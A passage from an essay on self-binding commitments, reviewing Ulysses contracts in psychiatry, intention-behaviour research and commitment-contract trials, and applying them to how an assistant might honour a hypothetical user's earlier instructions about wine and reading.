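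Dana's request about wine is less vulnerable to this objection, because she has presumably had evenings with and without wine and knows what both are like. But she may not know what a year without alcohol is like, and it could change how she sees her friends or her weekends. This gives her a reason to make a rule for a month and then reconsider, when she will know more.

### Contracts for a future illness

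The closest real practice is in psychiatry, where some patients use a document called a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, to request in advance treatment that they expect to refuse later. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) describes the case of Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. Her medication works well, but after a long healthy period she decides that she no longer needs it and stops taking it. She grows distrustful, hears voices and disappears, living on the streets until the police take her to hospital. She recovers, returns to work and eventually stops taking her medication again.

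Standing and Lawlor are interested in the stage between health and relapse, which they call spiralling. Lucy's symptoms have started to return, but she may still pass a legal test of competence, so doctors would normally have to accept her refusal. They give four arguments for following her contract instead, and mean them to work together:

- **Competence comes in degrees.** Lucy can be competent enough to pass the test and still be less competent than she was when she signed. Doctors could compare the two levels, or could set a higher threshold for a refusal that contradicts a contract.
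- **The contract protects what matters most to her.** Of two conflicting decisions, doctors should ask which fits better with the things she finds meaningful in her life.
- **The interference is temporary.** If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him, a passer-by may stop him to find out whether he knows. This is soft paternalism, which interferes only until it is clear that the person has made an informed and voluntary choice.
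- **Leaving her alone can also wrong her.** Standing and Lawlor accept that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it. But Lucy is vulnerable, her doctors have a duty of care and she asked them for this help, so withholding it may amount to neglect.

They concede that the last argument alone would produce only a stalemate between two wrongs. The third argument is probably the most important, because it answers an objection associated with John Stuart Mill, who thought the state should not enforce agreements that permanently give up a person's liberty, such as selling oneself into slavery. Lucy, by contrast, can cancel her contract whenever she is well.

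*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) lists further problems that critics raise in the ethical literature. Other people may influence the patient while she drafts the directive, clinicians may act on it too early, and she may have changed her mind since. Standing and Lawlor's safeguards address much of this. The patient must start the process herself while well, must have relapsed before, and can only choose a treatment that has already worked for her. She specifies the warning signs, who may intervene and for how long, and can state how much restraint is too much. A psychiatrist and a trusted third party help her draft the contract, a medical-legal body approves it, and she reviews it frequently.

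Many patients like the idea of binding a later self. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% endorsed such directives, and 89% of the endorsers explained that illness distorts their thinking. Another 12% rejected the idea, and 26 of those 65 people said their thinking when unwell was still valid. The true level of support may be lower, because the overall response rate was under 6% and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

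The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, but van Melle and colleagues report that completion rates have stayed very low, probably because few people know about the directives and the procedures are complex. They interviewed 21 people with experience of the Dutch system, including seven patients with a directive. Most patients and professionals named greater autonomy as the main benefit. A policy expert also said that having the document gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. The researchers recruited the patients through professionals who already used directives, so the interviews are better evidence of the possible benefits than of how common they are.

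### What carries over to Dana

The requirement of past episodes carries over in part. If Dana has tried to stop before, ordered wine on a Friday and regretted it the next day, her past behaviour supports her commitment request, because she was predicting a familiar problem. But Standing and Lawlor require earlier relapses partly because treatment can have unexpected effects. Declining to order a bottle of wine carries little of that risk, so an assistant could reasonably accept a request made on a user's first attempt to stop.

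Reduced competence is much harder to transfer to Dana's case. Standing and Lawlor count addiction among the illnesses they discuss, and *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that other writers have proposed such contracts for substance use disorder. Dana resembles these patients if she is dependent on alcohol or has already drunk most of a bottle, but not if she has had a long week and would enjoy a glass. The assistant has no psychiatrist to consult, and it can't treat the order itself as proof that her judgement has failed, because every reversal would then count as proof and she could never change her mind.

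A way to revoke the instruction carries over best, and Dana's wording makes it necessary. If the assistant took "whatever I tell you later" literally, she could never drink again with its help, which is the kind of permanent surrender that worried Mill. The assistant should therefore agree with her on a way to cancel when she makes the request. For instance, she might be able to cancel on any morning, with the change taking effect the next day. A delay guards against impetuous decisions without anyone having to judge her state of mind. Schelling noticed that legislators use delays for the same purpose, such as when they require two readings of a bill.

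An assistant doesn't need much of the rest of the psychiatric apparatus because the stakes are lower. A doctor who follows Lucy's contract may hold her in hospital and medicate her against her will. An assistant that won't place an order leaves Dana free to walk to the shop, so it needs less justification than the doctor does. It would need more to freeze her bank card or cancel an order she had placed herself.

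### Lapse or change of mind

In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) proposes that an earlier decision has authority over a person only insofar as it expresses, better than her later words do, values she still holds. Dana's instruction may pass this test, but the young Russian's promise fails it because the older man no longer has the ideals behind it.

When Dana asks for wine, she may be having a lapse or may have changed her mind. In a lapse, she still has the values behind her earlier instruction, but her request expresses them badly. In a change of mind, she has given up those values or has concluded on reflection that the rule doesn't serve them. Standing and Lawlor illustrate the difference with two versions of a case about a patient called Jack. In one, he makes an appointment with his doctor to cancel his contract. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says he has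 stopped taking his medication, and he insists he is fine. They adopt Ryan Spellecy's view that a genuine change of mind involves rationally reconsidering a plan, not just strongly wanting to abandon it. This test concerns how someone reached a decision, so Dana could pass it even if her doctor thought her new decision unwise.

People who disagree about the nature of the self can often agree once they know whether Dana is lapsing or has changed her mind. Parfit's remark about the smoker and Franklin-Hall's condition both favour her earlier instruction if she is lapsing and her later one if she has changed her mind. Only someone who accepted the Russian wife's reasoning would still side with the earlier instruction after a change of mind, and that reasoning could hardly apply after two weeks. The assistant can therefore usually ignore the metaphysics and look for signs that she has reconsidered,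 such as when she asks and whether she mentions the rule.

Some cases fit neither description. If Dana wants the wine for guests, she has kept both her values and her rule, and the assistant has misread the rule's scope. Someone might also change their mind every week, sincerely rejecting drinking on Monday and sincerely defending it on Friday, with good reasons each time. That brings back Schelling's question of fairness between two selves. Illness can also remove a person's values without the person reconsidering them. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether the former values of people with dementia should still count, although we don't ordinarily consult what someone used to care about.

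When the assistant cannot tell a lapse from a change of mind, it has to weigh two possible errors, as Schelling suggested for doubts about which self is authentic. Let *p* be the chance that Dana is lapsing, *L* the harm of ordering the wine if she is, and *D* the harm of refusing if she has changed her mind. Refusing does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *D* / (*L* + *D*). Suppose that *L* is 4 and that one needless refusal does her a harm of 1. If she can cancel the rule the next morning, *D* is 1, and the assistant should refuse whenever the chance of a lapse is above 20%. If she has no way to cancel and would face the same refusal on 16 Fridays, *D* is 16 and the threshold rises to 80%. The assistant can therefore be much less certain that she is lapsing and still hold her to the rule on Friday if she can easily cancel it afterwards.

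## What does past behaviour predict about an attempt to change?

Dana read on 4 of the last 30 evenings, so if nothing changes she will probably read on about 4 of the next 30. Her request is some reason to expect a change, and how strong a reason depends on how often people who intend to change do so. Psychologists call the difference between what people intend and what they do the intention-behaviour gap, and have been measuring it for about 50 years.

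### How much difference does an intention make?

People who intend to exercise do more of it than people who don't, but that may only be because regular exercisers intend to carry on. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments to test whether intentions cause behaviour. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their later behaviour with that of a comparison group. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group but outdid only about 64% of them in practice (50% would mean no effect).

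Some of the 0.36 change in behaviour probably came from something other than intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) describes 15 further experiments from the same meta-analysis in which the treatments barely affected intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, perhaps by making people more confident. The experiments that produced the 0.36 changed intentions by 0.59 more than these 15 did, but changed behaviour by only 0.16 more. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

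Newer meta-analyses found similar results. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) pooled 11 experiments on physical activity and found changes of 0.45 in intention and 0.15 in behaviour. McDermott and colleagues (2016) pooled 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating and found changes of 0.64 and 0.41. These results suggest that if an assistant encouraged Dana by talking about the pleasures of literature, it might considerably strengthen her intention to read, which she already has, but increase her reading much less.

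Conner and Norman report that intentions had an average correlation of 0.42 with later behaviour across 465 studies. In the 239 studies that also took past behaviour into account, the figure fell to 0.22. A person's past behaviour therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what their intention seems to predict. Even an assistant trying only to predict Dana's next evening would do better if it took her request into account.

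Intentions predict behaviour better when they last. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 among people with less stable ones. An assistant can easily check whether Dana's intention has lasted by asking her again a month after her request.

People who intend to be physically active fail to follow through a little under half the time. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross-section*, cite an estimate of 46%, and Jackson (2023), in *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity*, reports 47.6% from a newer meta-analysis. That meta-analysis also found that very few people exercised without intending to.

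A survey of 1,670 students, *From Intention to Enactment* (2026), can be used to examine the reverse question of how well behaviour predicts intention. About 67% of the students intended to exercise regularly in their free time. Among those who weren't doing so, 49% still intended to. Inactivity was therefore some evidence that a student didn't intend to exercise regularly, but an assistant that assumed this of every inactive student would have been wrong in about half the cases. The students reported their own intentions and activity, and Dana's case involves reading rather than exercise, so the figures are only a rough guide here.

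### Forecasts at the gym

A request like Dana's usually includes a prediction as well as a wish. She wants to read long books, and she may also expect to read on most evenings. People who sincerely want to do something can still be badly wrong about how much of it they will do.

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) used three years of records on 7,752 members of three US health clubs. Members who chose a monthly contract at $70 or more went about 4.4 times a month during their first six months, at $17.27 a visit. The clubs also sold a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. About 80% of these members would have saved money with the pass, and the average loss over a whole membership was about $600.

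To find out what gym users expected, DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a shopping mall. The interviewees forecast an average of 9.50 visits for the next month, while average attendance in the club records was 4.17. The records covered different people, so the comparison can't show how wrong any one interviewee was. But the forecast would explain why people chose the contracts, because someone who goes 9.5 times on a $70 contract pays about $7 a visit. When the interviewees were asked to suppose they would go five times a month, a more realistic number, 30 of the 48 preferred the pass, which was the sensible choice at that rate.

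Economists call people naive if they underestimate how present-biased they will be, and sophisticated if they forecast it correctly. A sophisticated gym member might choose a monthly contract on purpose, because visits that cost nothing extra are easier to make. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this could explain the high price per visit, but it doesn't explain members' inflated forecasts. It also doesn't explain why members let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and cancelling, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency is the simplest explanation, although pressure from sales staff could account for most of the findings.

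The members' records also contain two conflicting choices. An assistant that saw only their bank statements would take them for keen exercisers, while one that saw only the door log would think they hardly cared about exercise. Neither inference is safe. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn that anyone inferring preferences from the contracts alone would have concluded that monthly members went at least twice a week.

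The gym study gives the assistant reason to discount Dana's forecast heavily, but her wish much less. Suppose she expects to read on 20 of the next 30 evenings. If she overestimates as much as the gym users seem to have, she will read on about 9. Her own record suggests 4. The assistant should plan for between 4 and 9 evenings, and suggest that she borrow one novel before she pays for a year's subscription to a book service. It should also allow for differences between people. The median member on an expensive monthly contract went to the gym 3.5 times a month, but the most active tenth went about 10 times or more.

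### Serious films for later

Forecasts go wrong partly because people rank the same options differently at different times. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) studied choices between "vices", which give a small reward now at a large later cost, and "virtues", which have a small cost now and a large later reward. In their film experiment, people choosing a film to watch right away picked light films more often than people choosing for later. A blog post, *Four weddings and discount rate* (2009), describes a similar experiment from memory of a talk. About 60% chose *Four Weddings and a Funeral* over a highbrow film for the same night, and the proportions were roughly reversed when the viewing was a week away.

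In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for the same pattern among 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian postal DVD rental company. Customers paid a flat monthly fee, kept up to three films for as long as they liked, and listed the ones they wanted next. They were therefore choosing for the future when they ordered a film and for the present when they picked one to watch. The researchers scored each film on how much people feel they should watch it and how much they want to.

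Customers kept the serious films longer. The model predicted that the same person would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, for about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers who ordered two films in succession also returned the second one first in 13.3% of pairs when the first film was more serious, and in 11.3% when it was lighter.

That difference is small, so an assistant should be cautious about blaming Dana's whole record on the hour at which she chooses. It is probably an underestimate, though. Milkman and colleagues point out that in some pairs the customer had already watched the first film when the second arrived, so could not reverse the order. The customers were also choosing between discs they had ordered in advance, whereas Dana is choosing between a novel and a feed that never runs out.

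When Milkman and colleagues asked 121 people why they had watched films out of order, 64.5% said that the lighter film had been more appealing at the moment of choice, while 31.4% said that they were waiting until they were in the mood for the other film. Waiting for the right mood can be a good reason to put off a documentary, but the rental data also count against that explanation, because customers delayed less as they gained experience. They went on ordering serious films at least as often, which one would not expect if they had only liked the idea of documentaries.

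Dana's choice at nine o'clock therefore better predicts what she will do if the assistant changes nothing, but what she picks on Sunday for Wednesday is better evidence of how she would like to spend that day. The assistant could easily collect both by asking her each Sunday to pick something for the week.

### If-then plans and new settings

Dana's rate of 4 evenings in 30 reflects her present routine, so a different routine might change it. One of the easiest changes to make is an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. The person decides in advance how to respond to a particular situation, for example "if I have finished clearing the table, then I will sit in the armchair and open my book".

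Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found that such plans improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations. That is nearly twice the change in behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found for stronger intentions, although the two meta-analyses covered different experiments. A plan also suits someone like Dana, who already has the goal but lacks a time and place for it.

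Later results are more modest. Silicon Canals, a news site, describes two reviews from 2026. One covered 42 studies with 12,957 children and found a small-to-medium effect that varied a lot between studies. In the other, adults who made if-then plans reported eating about 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than people in active control groups. The effect on everyday habits like Dana's is probably closer to the fruit and vegetable result than to the average of 0.65.

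Observational studies fit the idea that planning helps. The students in *From Intention to Enactment* who acted on their intentions reported the most planning and the strongest exercise habits. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise and found that planning and self-monitoring statistically accounted for part of the link between intention and behaviour. Neither result proves that planning caused people to follow through, because people who are already succeeding may find it easier to plan.

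A change of setting can also interrupt an old habit. The psychologist Wendy Wood and her colleagues followed students transferring to another university and tracked how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television. The habits survived the move only if their circumstances stayed similar. When the circumstances changed, some students began to act on their intentions instead. Dana could try a smaller change of setting. If she always watches videos on the sofa with her tablet, she could read a paperback in another room, or start the novel on holiday.

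A thriller may also be a better start for Dana than *Middlemarch*, even if that is the kind of book she has in mind. Conner and Norman report that changes in people's behaviour followed whether they found an activity pleasant more closely than whether they thought it was good for them. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) lists enjoyment, confidence, a matching identity and few conflicting goals among the factors that make people more likely to act on an intention to exercise.

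Increasing a behaviour also seems easier than reducing one. In a meta-analysis of experiments on attitudes that Conner and Norman describe, treatments had larger effects when they aimed to increase a behaviour than when they aimed to reduce it. The assistant would therefore do better to ask Dana for an extra half hour of reading than for fewer videos. It should also expect giving up alcohol to be the harder of her two projects. Some people in her position also put money at stake.

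Conner and Norman add that intentions predict behaviour less well for people in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal takes them more time, money and effort. Someone who works two jobs may have the same record as Dana and want to read just as much.

### A first step for Dana

A low base rate is most useful for deciding how much to ask of her at first. If Dana has a 4 in 30 chance of reading on any evening, and the evenings are independent, her chances over the next week are:

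- at least one evening: 63%
- at least two evenings: 24%
- all seven evenings: less than one in a million

A plan to read every night will almost certainly fail by the weekend, and the failure may reduce her confidence, which helps people follow through. She would probably meet a target of one evening in the first week without help. With an if-then plan and a more enjoyable book, two evenings might be realistic.

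The average of 4 in 30 can also hide a large difference between settings. In the earlier example, Dana read on all 4 evenings when she sat down before eight and on none of the 26 when she sat down after nine. A standard correction for small samples adds one success and one failure to each group. Her estimated chance of reading is then 5/6, or 83%, after an early start and 1/28, or 4%, after a late one. On these figures, the assistant should leave her goal unchanged and help her sit down earlier.

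But she may have sat down early on those 4 evenings because she already felt like reading. If so, starting early on other evenings would achieve little. Averages from other people can't settle this, because, as Jekauc and colleagues warn, a pattern across a group often fails to hold within one person. They cite research in which more than 75% of the variation in daily physical activity came from differences between the same person's days. They suggest trials that randomly vary the support a person gets from one occasion to the next. With Dana's agreement, her assistant could run a simple one. Each afternoon for a month, it would toss a virtual coin to decide whether to suggest an early start, and afterwards compare how often she read on evenings with and without the suggestion.

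## Do commitment contracts help the people who ask for them?

There is no penalty for breaking an if-then plan. Dana could add one by telling her assistant to give $20 of her money to charity after any week when she doesn't read. That would be a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices. Her instruction about wine is another. When somebody else agrees to enforce the arrangement, economists call it a commitment contract.

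Many people accept such contracts. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies of take-up, nearly all from the preceding decade. On average, 37% of people accepted contracts with penalties and 45% accepted contracts that removed an option. It is less clear whether the contracts made them better off.

### The beta-delta model

Much of this research uses the beta-delta model of present bias. At time *t*, a person values what lies ahead as

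U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

where *u* is the benefit minus the effort in each period. Delta (δ) represents ordinary impatience, and shrinks an outcome a little more for every period of delay. Beta (β) shrinks everything that is not happening now by the same proportion. If β is 1, there is no present bias, and the lower it is, the stronger the bias. The task that Beshears and colleagues described, worth 1 in advance and −1 at the moment of action, was a case with β = ½ and δ = 1.

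Suppose a gym visit costs 6 units of effort on the day and brings 10 units of health later, again with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The visit is then worth:

- planned ahead: 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2
- on the day: −6 + (0.5 × 10) = −1

She plans to go but stays at home on the day. A penalty for staying at home will get her to the gym if it feels worse than going. Going feels like −1, so any penalty above 1 is enough if she pays it on the spot. If the charge appears on next month's card bill, she counts it at half its value, so it would have to be above 2.

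To choose the right penalty, she has to know her own β. Economists write β̂ (beta-hat) for the value she believes she will act on. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partly naive person has a value in between. In this example she thinks she needs a penalty just above 6 − 10β̂.

| Her belief about β | Penalty she chooses | What happens on the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
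| 0.50 (correct) | 1.1 | She goes |
| 0.55 (slightly too high) | 0.6 | She stays at home and pays 0.6 |
| 0.70 (much too high) | None, because she expects to go anyway | She stays at home and pays nothing |

The woman who is only slightly wrong about herself does worst, because she knows herself well enough to want a contract but not well enough to choose one that works. She would have been better off without one. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) proves a more general version of this result, in which anyone in the model who is partly naive and signs a contract picks too small a penalty.

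Sophisticated people, who know about their bias, have a different problem. If illness might stop them from following through, they risk paying the penalty for reasons unrelated to willpower. The stronger their bias, the larger the penalty they need and the more they stand to lose. In John's model, sophisticated people with a severe bias may therefore sensibly refuse to sign a contract.

Underestimating one's bias can be much more harmful than overestimating it. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, adapt an example in which someone can do a task on Thursday, Friday or Saturday. Suppose the effort is 1, 1.5 or 2.25 respectively, and she counts present effort double (equivalent to β = 0.5). On Thursday, a naive person compares 2 for doing it now with 1.5 for Friday, and waits. On Friday she compares 3 with 2.25, waits again,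 and does the task on Saturday, when it takes the most effort. A sophisticated person realises on Thursday that she would also put the task off on Friday. Her choice is therefore between 2 now and 2.25 on Saturday, so she does it at once.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that planners who know or overestimate their present bias never spend more than a fixed multiple of the least possible effort, however many steps a task has. For planners who underestimate it, the multiple can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When the aim is instead to collect rewards, planners who know their bias can do far worse than those unaware of it. But for an unpleasant task with a deadline, an assistant should probably help a user plan for somewhat less self-control than she expects to have.

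### Trials with savers, smokers and drinkers

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a trial of a savings account in the Philippines that blocked withdrawals until customers reached a date or an amount they had chosen. John reports that the account increased savings by 81% on average. But half of the customers made no deposits after the first, and only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within a year.

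In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months.

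The 3-point increase is an average over all the smokers offered a contract, and only 11% of them accepted. Out of 1,000 smokers, about 110 would have opened an account, and by John's figures about 37 would have passed the test and 73 would have failed. The offer would have produced about 30 extra passes, so most of those 37 probably owed their success to it. Those who failed lost an average of 277 pesos, a few dollars. A contract that most people break can still be worth offering if success matters enough and failure costs little. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which sells commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

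Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) reports the trial closest to Dana's instruction about wine. Participants in India chose between money for certain and the same amount only if they stayed sober. They had no financial reason to choose the conditional payment, yet about half did. About a third chose it even when it meant giving up some money. Those people provide the strongest evidence of a real wish to be bound, because someone who expected to be sober anyway would lose nothing by choosing the conditional payment when the amounts were equal. John counts Schilbach's contracts among the commitment devices that reduced heavy daytime drinking.

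John's own trial shows most clearly how a contract can go wrong. It involved 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines, nearly all women, who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees. John offered everyone a free ordinary savings account and help with a savings plan. John also offered a randomly chosen half a contract to save in fixed instalments, and offered a quarter a locked account like the one in the 2006 trial. People who signed the instalment contract chose a penalty, above a set minimum, that would go to charity if they fell three payments behind.

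On average, the instalment contract helped. By the date when people needed the money, those offered the contract had saved 429 pesos (about $10) more at the bank than the control group and were 12 percentage points more likely to have bought what they were saving for. The locked account added only 148 pesos to savings.

But the average combines two different groups. Of the 114 people who took the contract, 51 paid every instalment, and two-thirds of those signed up to "pre-order" another contract. The other 63 defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

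The people who defaulted may have been unlucky, since an illness or a lost job can ruin a sensible plan. John tested this by looking at when they defaulted. In a later survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 2.8% a week, so the defaults should have been spread out over time if emergencies caused them. Instead, 35 of the 114 people stopped paying immediately after the opening deposit.

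John thinks many of them had chosen the contract by mistake. About 80% of those who signed had picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed, which may have been too small to keep them saving. John also measured people's awareness of their own present bias, partly by asking how they would ideally divide ten free restaurant meals between two years and how they would be tempted to divide them. Among people with present bias, those who admitted to little temptation were more likely to sign and then default, while those who admitted to more were less likely to sign and chose larger penalties when they did. The measure is rough, but the model predicts this pattern for people who are partly naive about their bias.

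Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that worked on the trial, says this kind of failure is the norm. An exception is a trial by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, in which data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their pay for the day if they missed an output target. Workers chose their own targets but not the size of the penalty. The table uses figures that John collected.

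| Trial | What people could lose | Took the contract | Kept to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (savings) | Access to their savings | 28% | 50% made another deposit |
| Giné and colleagues (smoking) | Their deposits | 11% | 34% |
| Schilbach (alcohol) | That day's payment | 49% when it was free | 63% |
| John (instalments) | A penalty they chose | 27% | 45% |
| Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (work) | Half a day's pay | 36% | 97% |

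John attributes the workers' success to large stakes and cautious targets. This fits the model, but the workers also differed from the savers and smokers in other ways. For example, their task was to turn up to a job and type, which is probably easier than giving up cigarettes.

### Contracts to go to the gym less

Researchers usually assume that someone who accepts a contract to do more of something wants help doing it. Carrera and colleagues tested this assumption by also offering the opposite contract. They asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. On a separate page, members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came 11 times or fewer. Most members also answered both questions for thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

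49% of members took the contract to make at least 12 visits, and 31% took the contract to make fewer than 12. In the published version, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. A wish for self-control cannot explain both choices, because a member who wants help to reach 12 visits has no use for a contract that pays her only if she stays below 12.

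Carelessness doesn't seem to explain them either. Only 3.5% of members failed an attention check, and 95% answered two numeracy questions correctly. Members also understood that the contracts were different, since those who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet the terms of the "more" contract and less likely to meet those of the "fewer" contract.

Carrera and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Some people like to say yes to offers, or trust that an institution wouldn't offer them something useless. Others find it hard to work out what a contract is worth and make random errors, which inflate the apparent demand for anything few people want. If only 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, then 14% will take it: 4.5% who want it and 9.5% who don't.

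The experiment also measured self-knowledge in a way that did not depend on a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a member expects to go to the gym 8 times, and someone offers her an extra $1 per visit. As income, the offer is worth about $8. If she would give up $10 to get it, the other $2 must reflect the value she puts on being pushed to go. By this measure, members valued each extra visit at between $1.78 and $3.00 on average, so they knew to some extent that they would go less than they wanted to. But members who scored higher on this measure were barely more likely to take a contract.

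Better information reduced demand for the contracts. Carrera and colleagues showed some members, chosen at random, a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by one visit a week. These members became 8 percentage points less likely to take a contract to visit more often, yet the value they put on changing their behaviour roughly tripled. They seem to have become more aware that they needed help, but more doubtful that a penalty was the right kind.

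The contracts did increase attendance. In the last part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned some members the 12-visit contract, whether or not they had wanted it. Attendance rose by about 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who hadn't, so wanting the contract did not predict a larger response. About 35% of those who had wanted it missed the target and lost the $80.

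Carrera and colleagues then used the beta-delta model to estimate whether people gained overall. They put the average member's β at 0.55 and her belief about it at 0.84. They estimate that people who chose the 12-visit contract were $18.69 worse off on average, even after counting the health benefits of the extra exercise. Some lost the money, and others put off visits early in the month and then went too often at the end to avoid losing it. A reward of $1.90 per visit would have increased attendance as much as the contract did. If payments and penalties are treated as transfers between people, the reward would have produced a net benefit of $4.39 per member, compared with $1.21 for the contract.

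These losses are estimates from a model that treats people's long-run preferences as the correct ones. They also come from one gym and one type of contract, with money the researchers supplied. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts might do better. But the finding that people accepted contradictory offers doesn't depend on the model, and it shows that a request to be bound is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

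Dana's instruction is somewhat better evidence than a gym member's choice, because nobody offered her a contract. Politeness or random error can explain why someone ticks a box, but neither easily explains why Dana would forbid herself wine unprompted. An assistant that responded to every resolution by asking "Shall I hold you to that?" would lose this advantage. To test her self-knowledge better, the assistant could ask Dana on how many Fridays in the next two months she would order wine without the rule, and compare her answer with her record. If she says one and has ordered it on seven of the last eight Fridays, she probably doesn't yet know what kind of rule she needs.

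### Do people want to be bound or to keep their options open?

People also change their plans because they didn't know enough when they made them. In those cases, a contract could stop them from acting on what they have learned. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) draws on earlier theory to argue that uncertainty can produce the same pattern of choices as present bias.

Suppose a firm offers Dana $100 now or $130 in a year. She thinks the firm is equally likely to be certain to survive or to have a 50% chance of collapsing each year, so she gives it a 75% chance of surviving one year and a 62.5% chance of surviving two. The $130 is worth 0.75 × $130 = $97.50 to her, so she takes the $100. If the firm delays both payments by a year, the $100 is worth $75 and the $130 is worth $81.25, so she prefers to wait for the $130. An economist who asked her both questions today might conclude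 that she was present-biased, although she gives no extra weight to the present.

But in this example Dana would keep to her plan to wait. If the firm survives the first year, it is more likely to be sound, so the $130 is then worth about $108 to her. When she plans at noon to read but opens the videos at nine, by contrast, she has changed her mind. Uncertainty can explain that only if she learned something in between, such as how tired she would be.

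Cofone suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. People who know they will be tempted should be willing to pay to lock in a decision, while people who expect to learn something should be willing to pay to keep it open. In an online experiment, 357 Americans chose between a $7 Starbucks voucher, which required letting a website publish their name and favourite drink, and a $5 voucher that kept both private. They could decide immediately or wait a week for more information about the website. The voucher arrived at the same time either way.

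When neither option cost extra, 22% chose to wait. When waiting reduced the voucher by $1, 14% waited. When deciding immediately reduced it by $1, 61% waited and 10% paid to lock in the private voucher. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment and that uncertainty is the main reason they seem to neglect their privacy.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the direct comparison, 17 people paid for flexibility and 12 paid for commitment, a difference that could easily be chance. Cofone relies more on the large shift towards waiting when an immediate decision cost $1. But those people also received $1 more for waiting, so many may just have wanted the money. More people were also able to shift in that direction, because 78% had originally decided at once and 22% had waited. The $1 charge moved about half of the first group and a third of the second, which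 is a much less striking difference.

Even if Cofone is right about privacy, the result may not apply to Dana. People who share data usually don't know what companies will do with it. Cofone contrasts this with dieting and quitting smoking, where people understand the risks, promise themselves to stop and fail. Dana's wine belongs in that group. It is also hard to explain by uncertainty why John's savers gave up, since so many did so before much could have gone wrong.

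Uncertainty makes penalties riskier even for people who are tempted. Carrera and colleagues work through a case in which the effort of going to the gym varies evenly from day to day. If going isn't worth the effort on at least 20% of days, nobody who believes their β is 0.8 or higher should want any contract. Dana might therefore refuse a strict reading rule because she can't predict her evenings, but still want help on evenings when she is free. The assistant shouldn't take her refusal as a sign that she has no trouble with self-control.

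### Terms for an assistant's contracts

Most of the harm in these trials came from what people lost when they failed. An assistant can avoid much of it by declining or delaying an order instead of charging a fine. If it refuses to order wine and Dana walks to the shop, the rule has failed, but she has lost only a few minutes. She also doesn't need to know her own β, because there is no penalty to set. A refusal limits only what the assistant does, so the user can still act without it, which is an advantage when the original request might be partly mistaken.

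If Dana insists on putting money at stake, a token amount is a poor compromise. John's model implies that a minimum penalty helps partly naive people if it is large enough to work or to put them off signing. A minimum that does neither makes failure more expensive. The data-entry trial suggests combining a serious stake with an easy target, such as $30 on reading one evening a week instead of $2 on reading every night. The assistant should show her the record of 4 evenings in 30 before she agrees, and take the money on the day she fails. If she fails twice, it should suggest a different plan before it collects a third time.

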